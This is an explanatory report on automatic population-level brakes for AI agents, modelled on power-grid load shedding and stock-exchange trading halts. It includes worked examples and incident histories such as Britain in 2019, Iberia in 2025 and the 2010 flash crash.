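# Automatic brakes for populations of AI agents, modelled on load shedding, trading halts and rate limits

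## What a population-level brake is and why it does not look for a culprit

A population-level brake is a safety mechanism that slows or stops many members of a population at once when an aggregate measure crosses a limit. It acts without first finding out which member caused the trouble. Power grids disconnect customers when the supply frequency falls too far, exchanges halt trading after prices fall steeply, and online services refuse requests when too many arrive. Some researchers now propose similar brakes for AI agents, software systems that shop, book, negotiate and write code for their users. No brake covering agents from many organisations is known to be in general use.

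*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical case for such a brake. In a market such as household energy or insurance, a few sellers offer much the same service, and many agents shop on behalf of consumers. One seller cuts its price a little, and the agents, which all respond to the same prices, move their users to that seller together. The rush of customers leads the seller to raise its price. The agents then move their users to whichever seller is now cheapest, which raises its price in turn, and the cycle continues.

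Suppose three energy retailers each charge $100 a month, and a million households let an agent choose between them. Retailer A drops its price to $98 and receives a million switching requests within minutes. It has bought wholesale power for only a third of those households, so it has to buy the rest at short notice and raises its price to $104. The million households then leave for B and C, which still charge $100 and now face the same problem. Every agent has done what its user wanted, and an investigator who opened any one agent's log would find a sensible decision to save two dollars a month. The trouble comes from correlated behaviour, in which many agents take the same action at once because they share models, prompts or information. Bank runs and market crashes follow the same pattern and are much older than AI. According to Reid and colleagues, agents would add the speed and scale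 of algorithmic feedback to markets that have so far run at human pace.

### The parts of a brake

In this report, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result, and then plans again. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent. This loop matters in the energy market because each agent observes a new price that all the others helped to set. The number of agents matters too, because a deployer (the organisation or person that runs an agent) can start any number of copies from one design.

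A population-level brake has five parts. The trigger signal is the aggregate quantity that the brake monitors, and the threshold is the value at which the brake acts. The action is what the brake then does, such as impose a pause, a delay or a refusal. The allocation rule determines which members of the population the brake slows or cuts off, and by how much. Release is the return to normal operation.

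In the energy market, a comparison site where the agents place their orders could act as the brake. It counts the households that ask to change supplier each hour (the trigger signal) and acts when the count reaches twenty times its usual level (the threshold). It then holds switching requests in a queue (the action) and lets through 20,000 each hour, chosen at random (the allocation rule). It lifts the restriction once new requests have stayed near their usual level for a day (the release). None of these steps requires anyone to examine an agent. Retailer A now gains 20,000 households in the first hour instead of a million. It can see the queue and change its price while most of the queued households can still stay with their current supplier.

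Reid and colleagues list two remedies for this kind of instability. One is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The other is monitoring of switching across marketplaces that would trigger pauses or rate limits (caps on the number of actions in a given period). Only the monitoring scheme is a brake in the sense defined above, because a delay that is always on has no threshold. Reid and colleagues expect delays to damp the feedback as well as slow it, but this seems doubtful if the delay is the same for everyone. If every request waits one hour, the million households still arrive together, an hour later. The delay gives people useful time to notice and step in, but the surge shrinks only if the requests go through at different times.

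### How it differs from stopping one agent or one model

An agent-level limit restricts a single agent based on its own behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend several, including hard caps on how often an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it calls its tools. These caps catch an agent that is stuck in a loop or spending wildly. They do nothing in the energy market, where each agent places one order and then another some hours later. A cap low enough to block those orders would make the agent useless on an ordinary day.

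Revoking an agent's access has the same drawback, and it also requires somebody to identify the agent. If one of the million loses access, the other 999,999 keep doing what it did.

Shutting down a model is a much blunter measure. A model provider (the company that runs a model) can stop every agent that depends on that model. This would stop a large part of the shopping agents, but it would also stop agents that were booking flights or repairing software, while shopping agents built on other companies' models went on switching. The brake on the comparison site selects agents by their collective effect on one market, whatever model they use, and leaves the rest of their work alone.

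"Brake" is clearer here than "circuit breaker", which writers on AI use for several different things. In software engineering, a circuit breaker is a pattern in which one program stops calling another after too many failed calls, and tries again after a wait. In research on language models, it is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts a harmful answer, which cuts the answer off. In financial markets, it is a halt for everyone that starts when an aggregate figure passes a limit, and this is what "brake" means here. Reid and colleagues take the term "circuit breaker" from markets but apply it to per-agent caps as well as to halts across a population.

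### Why the search for a culprit can fail

Looking for the agent at fault is often the right response to an accident, but it fails when no such agent exists. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. In their example, an organisation gives its agents a shared daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its task, and the pool runs out long before the reset. Every agent then stalls, including the ones that used little.

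Agents can cause a failure together even when they are doing different things. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an article by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, opens with an invented incident in which a database is responding slowly. One agent, responsible for performance, doubles the database's capacity. A second, responsible for cost, detects what looks like waste and starts merging database instances. A third reroutes traffic through the database. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent's log contains an error.

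Vaccaro supports the story with three real outages from 2025, at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and at Cloudflare. None of the faults he describes involved AI agents. At Cloudflare, a permissions change made a query return duplicate results, a configuration system turned these into a valid but oversized file, and a proxy server correctly rejected the file for its size. These cases are good evidence that a system can fail while its components each do their job, but weaker evidence that such failures cannot be explained. Vaccaro can set out each sequence in a few lines, although all three explanations came after the outage.

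Finding a culprit can also take too long. In Vaccaro's invented incident, the collapse takes two minutes and working out what happened takes three days. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene, and that procedures that pass decisions up a chain of human reviewers become overloaded. A brake needs only the aggregate figure, which a computer can check continuously, so the investigation can wait until afterwards.

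Another difficulty is that when agents belong to different organisations, each organisation can log only what its own agents did. In the energy market, the comparison site would hold the orders, each deployer would hold its agents' instructions and reasoning, and each retailer would know its own sales, but nobody could put the whole sequence together. Reid and colleagues describe a remedy in which all participants share one system of agent identities and sign their sections of a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature commits a participant to its account but does not prove that the account is true. Even inside one company, the records may not show which agent acted, for instance when several people's agents use the same service account.

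It may also be impossible to trace an agent in the log to a person. The standard example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone, and that the database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple script could have added millions more, and it could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

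On a site like that, a ban does little to stop an offender, because a new identity is free. A cap of ten posts an hour for each agent would still allow the average Moltbook owner 880 posts an hour across all their agents. The database also exposed the tokens that agents used to prove their identity. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, anyone who held a valid token could act in that agent's name, so a log entry would not have established who was responsible.

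Moltbook was an extreme case. Its founder said he had not written a line of its code, though its operators closed the holes within hours of each report. Payment networks do much better. Reid and colleagues cite Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's authority. Better identities and shared logs could eventually remove much of the attribution problem. They would not slow events down or help with diffuse causation, where even complete records lead only to the whole set of agents. The argument for a brake that ignores blame rests mainly on those two limits.

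### How many agents there are

The number of people with an AI agent grew very quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Reaching that number took a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). The number of accounts does not show how many people use Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, using internal company data from some weeks after the launch, that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

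AI agents still handle only small sums of money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. But agent orders are growing quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), using data from the company's own merchant network, put them that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Lack of trust may slow this growth for a while. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

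On these figures, shopping agents could not yet move a national market as in the energy example. Companies also do not often link their agents deliberately. In industry consultations for their report, Reid and colleagues found that most organisations in mid-2026 were running agents for internal work or narrowly restricted ones for customers. They still argue for building population-level monitoring and halts early, because these are cheaper to build while the environment is forming and may be impossible to add later. That is a reasonable argument for preparation, but it is less help in choosing a threshold now, when there is so little ordinary agent traffic to measure it against.

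### The price of not looking

A brake that applies regardless of fault will stop some agents that did nothing wrong. In the energy market, a household that is moving tonight and needs a supplier by morning waits in the same queue as households switching to save two dollars. Exempting urgent cases would require the comparison site to judge individual requests again, which the brake was meant to avoid, and deployers would soon have their agents mark every request as urgent.

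The harm a brake does is hardest to defend after a false trip, when it acts although there was no danger. Suppose retailer A cut its price because it had secured a large, cheap supply and could serve everyone. The count of switching requests would look the same. The site would impose its queue, and a million households would keep paying the higher price for hours or days, with no benefit to anybody.

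Sometimes there is a culprit, such as one owner who runs thousands of agents to flood a service. A brake then keeps the service running, but it slows all the other users too and lets the owner carry on at reduced speed, so somebody still has to find the owner.

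## How power grids shed load automatically

Power grids have used a population-level brake for more than half a century. Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest. In the automatic form, relays in local substations do this within a fraction of a second when supply suddenly falls short. Engineers call this under-frequency load shedding because a drop in the supply's frequency triggers it. US utilities adopted it widely in the late 1960s, after a 1965 blackout across the north-east, according to Jones, Sibhat and colleagues (2025) in *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts Under Low System Inertia*.

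### Why the frequency falls

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. In conventional power stations, heavy spinning rotors produce these cycles, and they turn in step across the whole grid. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The rotors still turning supply the difference from their own energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

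The speed of the fall depends on the size of the deficit and on how much energy the rotors hold. Engineers express that energy as the inertia constant H, which is the energy stored at normal speed divided by the rated power of the system. An H of 4 seconds means that the rotors hold as much energy as the system delivers in four seconds at full output. Manson, Zweigle and Yedidi (2013), in *Case Study*, give typical values of 8 seconds for a large utility and 4 seconds for a large oil refinery with its own generators. The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is then:

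(power deficit ÷ system capacity) × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × H)

The factor of 2 arises because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses generation equal to 10% of its capacity. The frequency starts to fall at 0.1 × 50 ÷ 8, or 0.625 Hz per second. Britain's first threshold for shedding is 48.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz below normal, so this grid would reach it in about 1.9 seconds. With an H of 2 seconds, the frequency would fall twice as fast and reach the threshold in just under one second. H is falling on many grids because solar panels have no rotor and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics that separate their rotors from the grid's frequency.

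The formula describes only the first moments of the fall. As the frequency drops, governors on the remaining power stations open their valves and raise output, and reserve generators and batteries add more. Ordinary electric motors draw less power as they slow down, although motors controlled by electronic drives do not. These responses slow the fall, but more generators may disconnect as conditions get worse, which both enlarges the deficit and reduces H. The formula also treats the grid as a single rotor with one frequency everywhere, and it ignores voltage.

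### How a scheme works

Engineers design a scheme by starting from the worst loss of supply they consider plausible. Jones and colleagues work through the example of a utility in New Mexico and Texas with a summer peak of 6,200 MW. Its worst case is losing every line that imports power while those lines carry 1,345 MW. The engineers round this up to 1,500 MW of demand to shed and divide it into, say, three blocks of 500 MW. The utility's largest generator produces 540 MW, so shedding the first block would nearly make up for its failure.

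Each block then needs a frequency threshold. Normal operation on a 60 Hz grid extends down to 59.5 Hz. Low frequency damages steam turbines, which can run at full load for 90 minutes at 58.8 Hz but for only one minute at 57.6 Hz. At 57 Hz, generators may disconnect at once to prevent damage. The thresholds therefore have to fit between 59.5 and 57 Hz. Jones and colleagues suggest 59.3, 59.0 and 58.7 Hz for three blocks.

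The relays that shed load are small devices in substations. Each one measures the frequency of the voltage at its own location. If the frequency stays below a stored threshold for a set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker and cuts off a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood or a factory. The relay needs no command from a control room. National Grid ESO, then Britain's national operator, explained after a disturbance in 2019 that the regional network companies choose the settings in advance. Every relay on a connected grid measures almost the same frequency, so hundreds of relays act as one scheme even if all communication between them fails.

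The delay helps prevent false trips. Lightning or a short circuit can distort the voltage so badly that a relay measures the wrong frequency, but a delay of six cycles (a tenth of a second) is usually long enough to outlast the fault. A relay serving a factory with large motors needs a delay of about a third of a second. If the factory's supply line opens, the motors keep turning for a moment and generate a fading voltage whose frequency drops quickly. With a shorter delay, the relay would disconnect the factory as if the whole grid were short of power.

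Britain divides its demand into nine blocks. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), by a committee of government, regulator and industry, lists the settings for England and Wales:

| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | Share of demand shed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% |
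| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 55% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | 60% |

The network companies spread each block across their regions as evenly as they can. The last threshold was 47.0 Hz until 2007, when a technical panel raised it out of concern that the lower stages would act too late in an extreme event.

Shedding load in stages means nobody has to calculate the size of the deficit, because if the first block is not enough, the frequency keeps falling and triggers the second. This works well only if the frequency falls slowly relative to the equipment's response time. The grid in the earlier example has a 10% deficit and an H of 4 seconds. With the British thresholds, and a relay and breaker that together need 0.2 seconds, its frequency crosses 48.80 Hz after 1.92 seconds. The first block disconnects at 2.12 seconds, when the frequency is about 48.68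 Hz, already below the next two thresholds. The second block closes the deficit, and the third then disconnects another 10% of demand unnecessarily. With an H of 8 seconds, the same relays stop the fall at 48.71 Hz after shedding exactly 10%.

Shedding too much load is dangerous as well as wasteful. The surplus power raises the grid's frequency, and generators may disconnect if the frequency gets too high.

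### Britain in 2019

The British scheme had a real test on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire at 16:52. Hornsea-1, an offshore wind farm, dropped from 799 MW to 62 MW, the steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station stopped, and many small generators disconnected. The operator held enough fast reserve to replace 1,000 MW, but the losses came to at least 2,000 MW.

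The reserve stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency had begun to recover when one of Little Barford's gas turbines also stopped. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding disconnected about 900 MW, or just over a million customers, which was enough to reverse the fall. The operator called up another 1,240 MW of reserve and brought the frequency back to 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning strike. All customers had power again within 45 minutes. Operators have to replace the missing supply before reconnecting customers, because reconnecting them sooner would recreate the deficit.

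The brake worked, but it shed 4% of demand instead of the planned 5%, partly because the planned figure assumed a cold winter peak. One company in Scotland disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 Hz because a relay was set wrongly. Those customers should have kept their supply until the frequency fell to 48.5 Hz.

Most of the disruption people remember came from equipment the scheme never disconnected. According to UKERC's *What happened on August 9th*, two types of commuter train had power converters that shut down at 49.0 Hz, and some of them stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. The stranded trains blocked main lines for hours, and E3C counted 371 cancelled services and 873 delayed ones. The trains' threshold was higher than the grid's load-shedding threshold, so any event serious enough to trigger load shedding would stop them first. An oil refinery also shut itself down to protect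 its equipment and took several weeks to resume full operation.

The relays disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, all of which had back-up power. British rules did not require network companies to exempt essential services. The companies had some discretion, but a relay cuts off a whole feeder, which a hospital usually shares with ordinary customers. Exempting a feeder also leaves less demand to shed.

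### Texas in 2021

Load shedding that exempts nobody can cut off the grid's own supply. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. For more than two days, the Texas grid had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, equal to nearly half its record winter demand. The shortage lasted too long for automatic relays, which handle the first seconds of an emergency, so operators ordered local companies to disconnect customers by hand. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC, reports that the Texas operator shed load continuously for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW.

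Many Texan power stations burn gas, and producing and processing that gas takes electricity. FERC found that most of the gas facilities it surveyed were not on any list of protected customers. Some of them lost power when operators shed load, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations during an electricity shortage. The cold did most of the damage, and the size of load shedding's contribution is unknown because the weather was also cutting power to gas facilities.

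The outages were also much harder to share out than in Britain. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability standards body NERC, reports that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Operators had trouble rotating the cuts between areas and keeping them off the circuits that belonged to the automatic scheme. The second problem matters because a relay sheds no load by opening a feeder that is already off, so each automatic circuit used for a planned cut leaves the scheme with less load to shed in a sudden emergency.

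### South Australia in 2016

In South Australia, the load-shedding relays acted too slowly. On 28 September 2016, storms caused several faults on the transmission network within two minutes, and each fault made the voltage dip. Several wind farms were set to ride through only a limited number of dips, so they stopped producing, which cut supply by about 450 MW. The lines from neighbouring Victoria made up the difference until they exceeded their limit and disconnected.

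Jones and colleagues put the lost imports at about 900 MW, or 49% of the power in the newly isolated grid. Conventional generators with rotors in step with the grid supplied only 18% of its generation. The frequency fell at up to 6 Hz per second. By the formula above, these figures imply an H of about 2 seconds. At 6 Hz per second, the frequency would pass all nine British thresholds in a sixth of a second, before the first breaker had opened. Every stage of the South Australian scheme operated, but not fast enough, and the whole state lost power.

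In a similar American case, speed was one problem and the loss of generators was another. In 2011 an area of southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico lost 3,400 MW of imports while demand was 7,300 MW, and the frequency fell at 2 to 3 Hz per second. The relays shed about 3,800 MW of load, more than the original deficit, but generators producing 600 MW had disconnected in the meantime. That left the area 200 MW short, and it blacked out.

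One response is to have relays measure how fast the frequency is falling as well as how low it is. Jones and colleagues, who are seeking a patent on such a scheme, tested it in simulations of a 2,000 MW grid. With wind farms replacing two thirds of the conventional generation, a traditional scheme ended in a blackout in 40% of the cases, while theirs never did. These are the inventors' own results on one model grid. Manson and colleagues had earlier pointed out that the same deficit makes the frequency fall faster when fewer generators are running. If a refinery with an H of 4 seconds and 125 MW of generators loses 25 MW of imports, the frequency falls by 1.25 Hz per second. With only half of those generators running, it falls by 2.5 Hz per second, and a relay that estimates the deficit from the rate of fall alone sheds 50 MW instead of 25 MW. Their solution is a central controller that tracks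 inertia and chooses what to shed. It can be more accurate, but it depends on communication links that the simple relays don't need.

### Iberia in 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, although load shedding worked as intended. The blackout started with a voltage problem. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when they reduced output around 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

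At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. It had been delivering 355 MW from wind and solar plants and absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and brought other plants closer to their limits (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*). Another 727 MW of generation disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe's and its frequency was dropping, and five seconds later it had collapsed.

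Load shedding took place within those five seconds. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, gives the sequence in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). At 49.5 Hz, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, and at 49.3 Hz they disconnected another 588 MW. From 49.0 Hz, they disconnected factories and households. Disconnecting the pumps first did little harm to people, because a reservoir can stop filling for a while before anyone notices. Meanwhile, a direct-current link set to constant power kept exporting 1,000 MW to France.

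ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, concludes that shedding could not stop the blackout because the cause was overvoltage. Red Eléctrica argues that shedding made the voltage problem worse and carried it into the northern half of the country. The operator has an interest in how investigators share out the blame, but the physics supports its argument. Disconnecting customers was right for the frequency, but it also removed the reactive power they absorb, and lines that carry less power tend to raise the voltage. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes this lost absorption.

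According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but extra inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. Spain and Portugal both already had more than the 2 seconds of inertia that ENTSO-E recommends, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). The panel recommended automatic voltage control and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes as well as to frequency.

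### Feeders with rooftop solar

Load shedding helps only when the disconnected feeder is drawing power from the grid. Suppose the homes on one feeder use 5 MW. At night, disconnecting them relieves the grid of 5 MW. On a bright morning, their solar panels produce 4 MW, so disconnecting them relieves it of only 1 MW. At noon the panels produce 7 MW, so the feeder exports 2 MW to its neighbours. If a relay disconnects the feeder then, the grid's power shortage gets worse. The homes lose power too, because most rooftop systems shut down when the grid supply stops.

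Something like this may already have happened in Britain in 2019, with small generators of several kinds. The national operator's simulations indicated that about 550 MW of local generation went off when the first stage acted, most likely because it was on the disconnected feeders. If all of it was, and if the 900 MW shed was the total power customers were using, the grid gained only about 350 MW from disconnecting a million customers. E3C warns that the 550 MW estimate comes from a simplified model.

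A relay can avoid the worst case by checking the direction of the flow and leaving an exporting feeder connected. Engineers call this reverse-power blocking, and the panel on the Iberian blackout proposed it as part of a wider update of load shedding. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's solutions as deployable with existing technology. But even with blocking, an exporting feeder contributes nothing to the 60% of demand that the British scheme is supposed to be able to shed, and disconnecting a feeder that still imports a little cuts off its customers for almost no benefit to the grid.

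A better remedy is to measure each feeder continuously and disconnect those drawing the most power. Manson and colleagues' controller selects loads this way at industrial sites. On a national grid, this method requires data that operators often lack. Before the Iberian blackout, operators could not observe most solar installations below 1 MW, and they still do not know exactly how many of these disconnected.

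### What makes frequency a good signal

Frequency suits this purpose because it is a direct physical result of the imbalance that the brake has to correct. A cheap device can measure it at any socket, so nobody has to add up reports from power stations, and no customer can misstate the total. Normal variation is also small compared with the distance to the 48.8 Hz threshold, since the British operator keeps the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz almost all the time. E3C found only one other loss of generation in the 25 years before the 2019 event that had caused disconnections on this scale.

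Besides a good signal, load shedding needs relays that act faster than the frequency falls. Disconnecting a feeder must also reduce the power deficit, which it does not do if the feeder supplies solar power or runs the pumps for a power station's gas. Other equipment must tolerate the frequencies at which the scheme operates. In Britain, about 200 MW of small generators unexpectedly switched off at 49 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. Finally, the scheme works only when the danger is a power shortage, because frequency gives little warning of a dangerous voltage.

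Load shedding relies on reserves to cover ordinary failures before it acts and to replace the missing supply afterwards. Britain's operator spent more than £270 million on reserves in 2018/19. After the blackout, E3C asked it to study whether to hold enough to cover a loss like that of 9 August without disconnecting anybody. Customers would pay for the extra reserve every year to avoid a power cut of at most 45 minutes, which had happened twice in 25 years.

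## How exchanges halt trading

Stock exchanges stop trading for everyone at once when prices move too far, regardless of who is buying or selling. The main difference from load shedding is that traders can anticipate a halt and act before it. A household can't see the grid's frequency and gains nothing by reacting before a relay opens, but a fund manager watches prices all day, knows the threshold, and may sell before trading stops. Much of the argument about trading halts is over how often traders do this.

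### The market-wide halt in the United States

US exchanges agreed on their first market-wide halts in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 22.6% in one day. Connault writes in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* that the halts were meant to give people more information in an extreme market and more chance to assess it.

The trigger signal today is the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, compared with its close on the previous day:

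| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so after a halt at 5,580 the index can cross that value again without stopping trading.

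The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a committee of exchanges and large trading firms, describes the sequence of a halt. A central data processor calculates the three thresholds before the market opens and checks the index every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index reaches a threshold, the processor sends a message, and the exchanges halt trading in more than 9,000 stocks and about 900,000 series of options. On many exchanges, traders can still enter and cancel orders during the halt, but no order executes. After 15 minutes, each stock reopens with an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and executes as many as possible at a single price.

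The exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds. They first set them at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12% and 19%. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on 27 October a fall of only 4.54% was enough to reach the first one and stop trading for half an hour. The Dow lost another 200 points in the 24 minutes after the market reopened, and the second threshold closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, in effect judged this a false trip, because the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and they found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%, 20% and 30%. The current figures date from 2012, and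 the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent.

### Price bands for single stocks

A separate system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), covers individual stocks, so the population here is everyone who trades one stock. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price, and trades must stay within a band of 5% either side of it, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, a 15-second wait begins. Nobody may trade below $23.75, but buyers can still accept the offers at that price. If they take them all, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. Otherwise trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange and then reopens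 with an auction. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider still for shares that cost $3 or less.

The 15-second wait works like the short delay in a load-shedding relay, which keeps a passing disturbance from tripping the relay. In 2025 prices reached the edge of a band and started the wait 97,195 times, but only 10,763 of those waits ended in a pause. There were about 43 pauses on an average trading day, and the year's total was up from 8,787 in 2024.

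Because the reference price is the stock's average over the previous five minutes, the bands respond to the speed of a move, while the market-wide halt responds to its size. A stock that loses 30% evenly over an hour never pauses because its price stays close to that average, but the same fall in ten seconds would stop trading in it at once.

The rules for daytime trading did not change substantively in 2025, but new rules for overnight trading followed in 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others were to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides price bands for those hours, which stay fixed all night. The lower band is 20% below the lower of two evening prices, and the upper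 band is 20% above the higher. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from the price it is based on.

When a stock's price reaches one of these bands, its main exchange can choose to halt trading, but the halt is not automatic. A halted stock stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, and an auction at 2 a.m. might attract very few buyers. The SEC prefers to let a halted stock reopen when more people are trading. The exchanges call this a first phase and will propose final rules once they have data.

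European exchanges also interrupt trading in single stocks, but each sets its own limits, and no index triggers a halt across the whole continent. If an order on Xetra, the main German trading platform, would execute too far from recent prices, the platform switches the stock to an auction that lasts a couple of minutes and ends at a random moment. Deutsche Börse, which runs Xetra, has traditionally kept the exact limits secret, whereas American traders can calculate every price band to the cent.

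### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The single-stock bands are a response to the fall of 6 May 2010, which triggered no market-wide halt. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow dropped to about 9% below the previous day's close, and it rebounded within minutes. The first market-wide threshold at the time was a 10% fall, and even that would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

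*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of individual trades in S&P 500 futures, traces the fall to a large but brief imbalance between long-term sellers and long-term buyers. Short-term traders bought the excess contracts, but only at a steep discount. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, behaved as they had on the three previous days, and the paper concludes that they did not cause the crash.

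The futures market did have its own brake. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order, starting a chain of sales. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, explains in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that its system checks for such chains. If the waiting stop orders would move the price outside a set range, in this case 6 index points either side of the market, the system suspends trading for a few seconds while traders enter, change or cancel orders. It suspended trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The futures reached their lowest price of the day in that same second and then rose.

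CME Group argues that the pause brought in buyers and led to the rebound. This is plausible, because the pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and gave buyers time to respond. But a brake like this acts when a fall is at its steepest, which is also when the price is most likely to look cheap to long-term investors. According to *The Flash Crash*, long-term buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices up. One event with no comparison can't show whether they needed the five-second pause or would have bought at that price anyway.

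Other prices from the same minutes give little evidence of whether the pause made the futures recover. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to rise at about the same time as the futures, but traders keep the two prices close together, so the fund would have followed the futures whatever made them rise. Some individual stocks continued to fall. Procter & Gamble reached its low 107 seconds after the pause began, and the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent 39 seconds after that. These stocks may have kept falling because the pause didn't apply to them, or because they had fewer buyers.

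The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading, which it applied to Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and to Accenture at 2:46:10. This diverted sell orders to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers, and both prices dropped further. US exchanges later adopted price bands that halt trading in a stock on all of them at the same time.

### More than a thousand pauses in one day

The bands' most severe test was on 24 August 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after falls abroad. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell to at least 10% below their previous close, according to an SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index fell by less than 6%, so there was no market-wide halt, but the single-stock bands caused 1,278 pauses.

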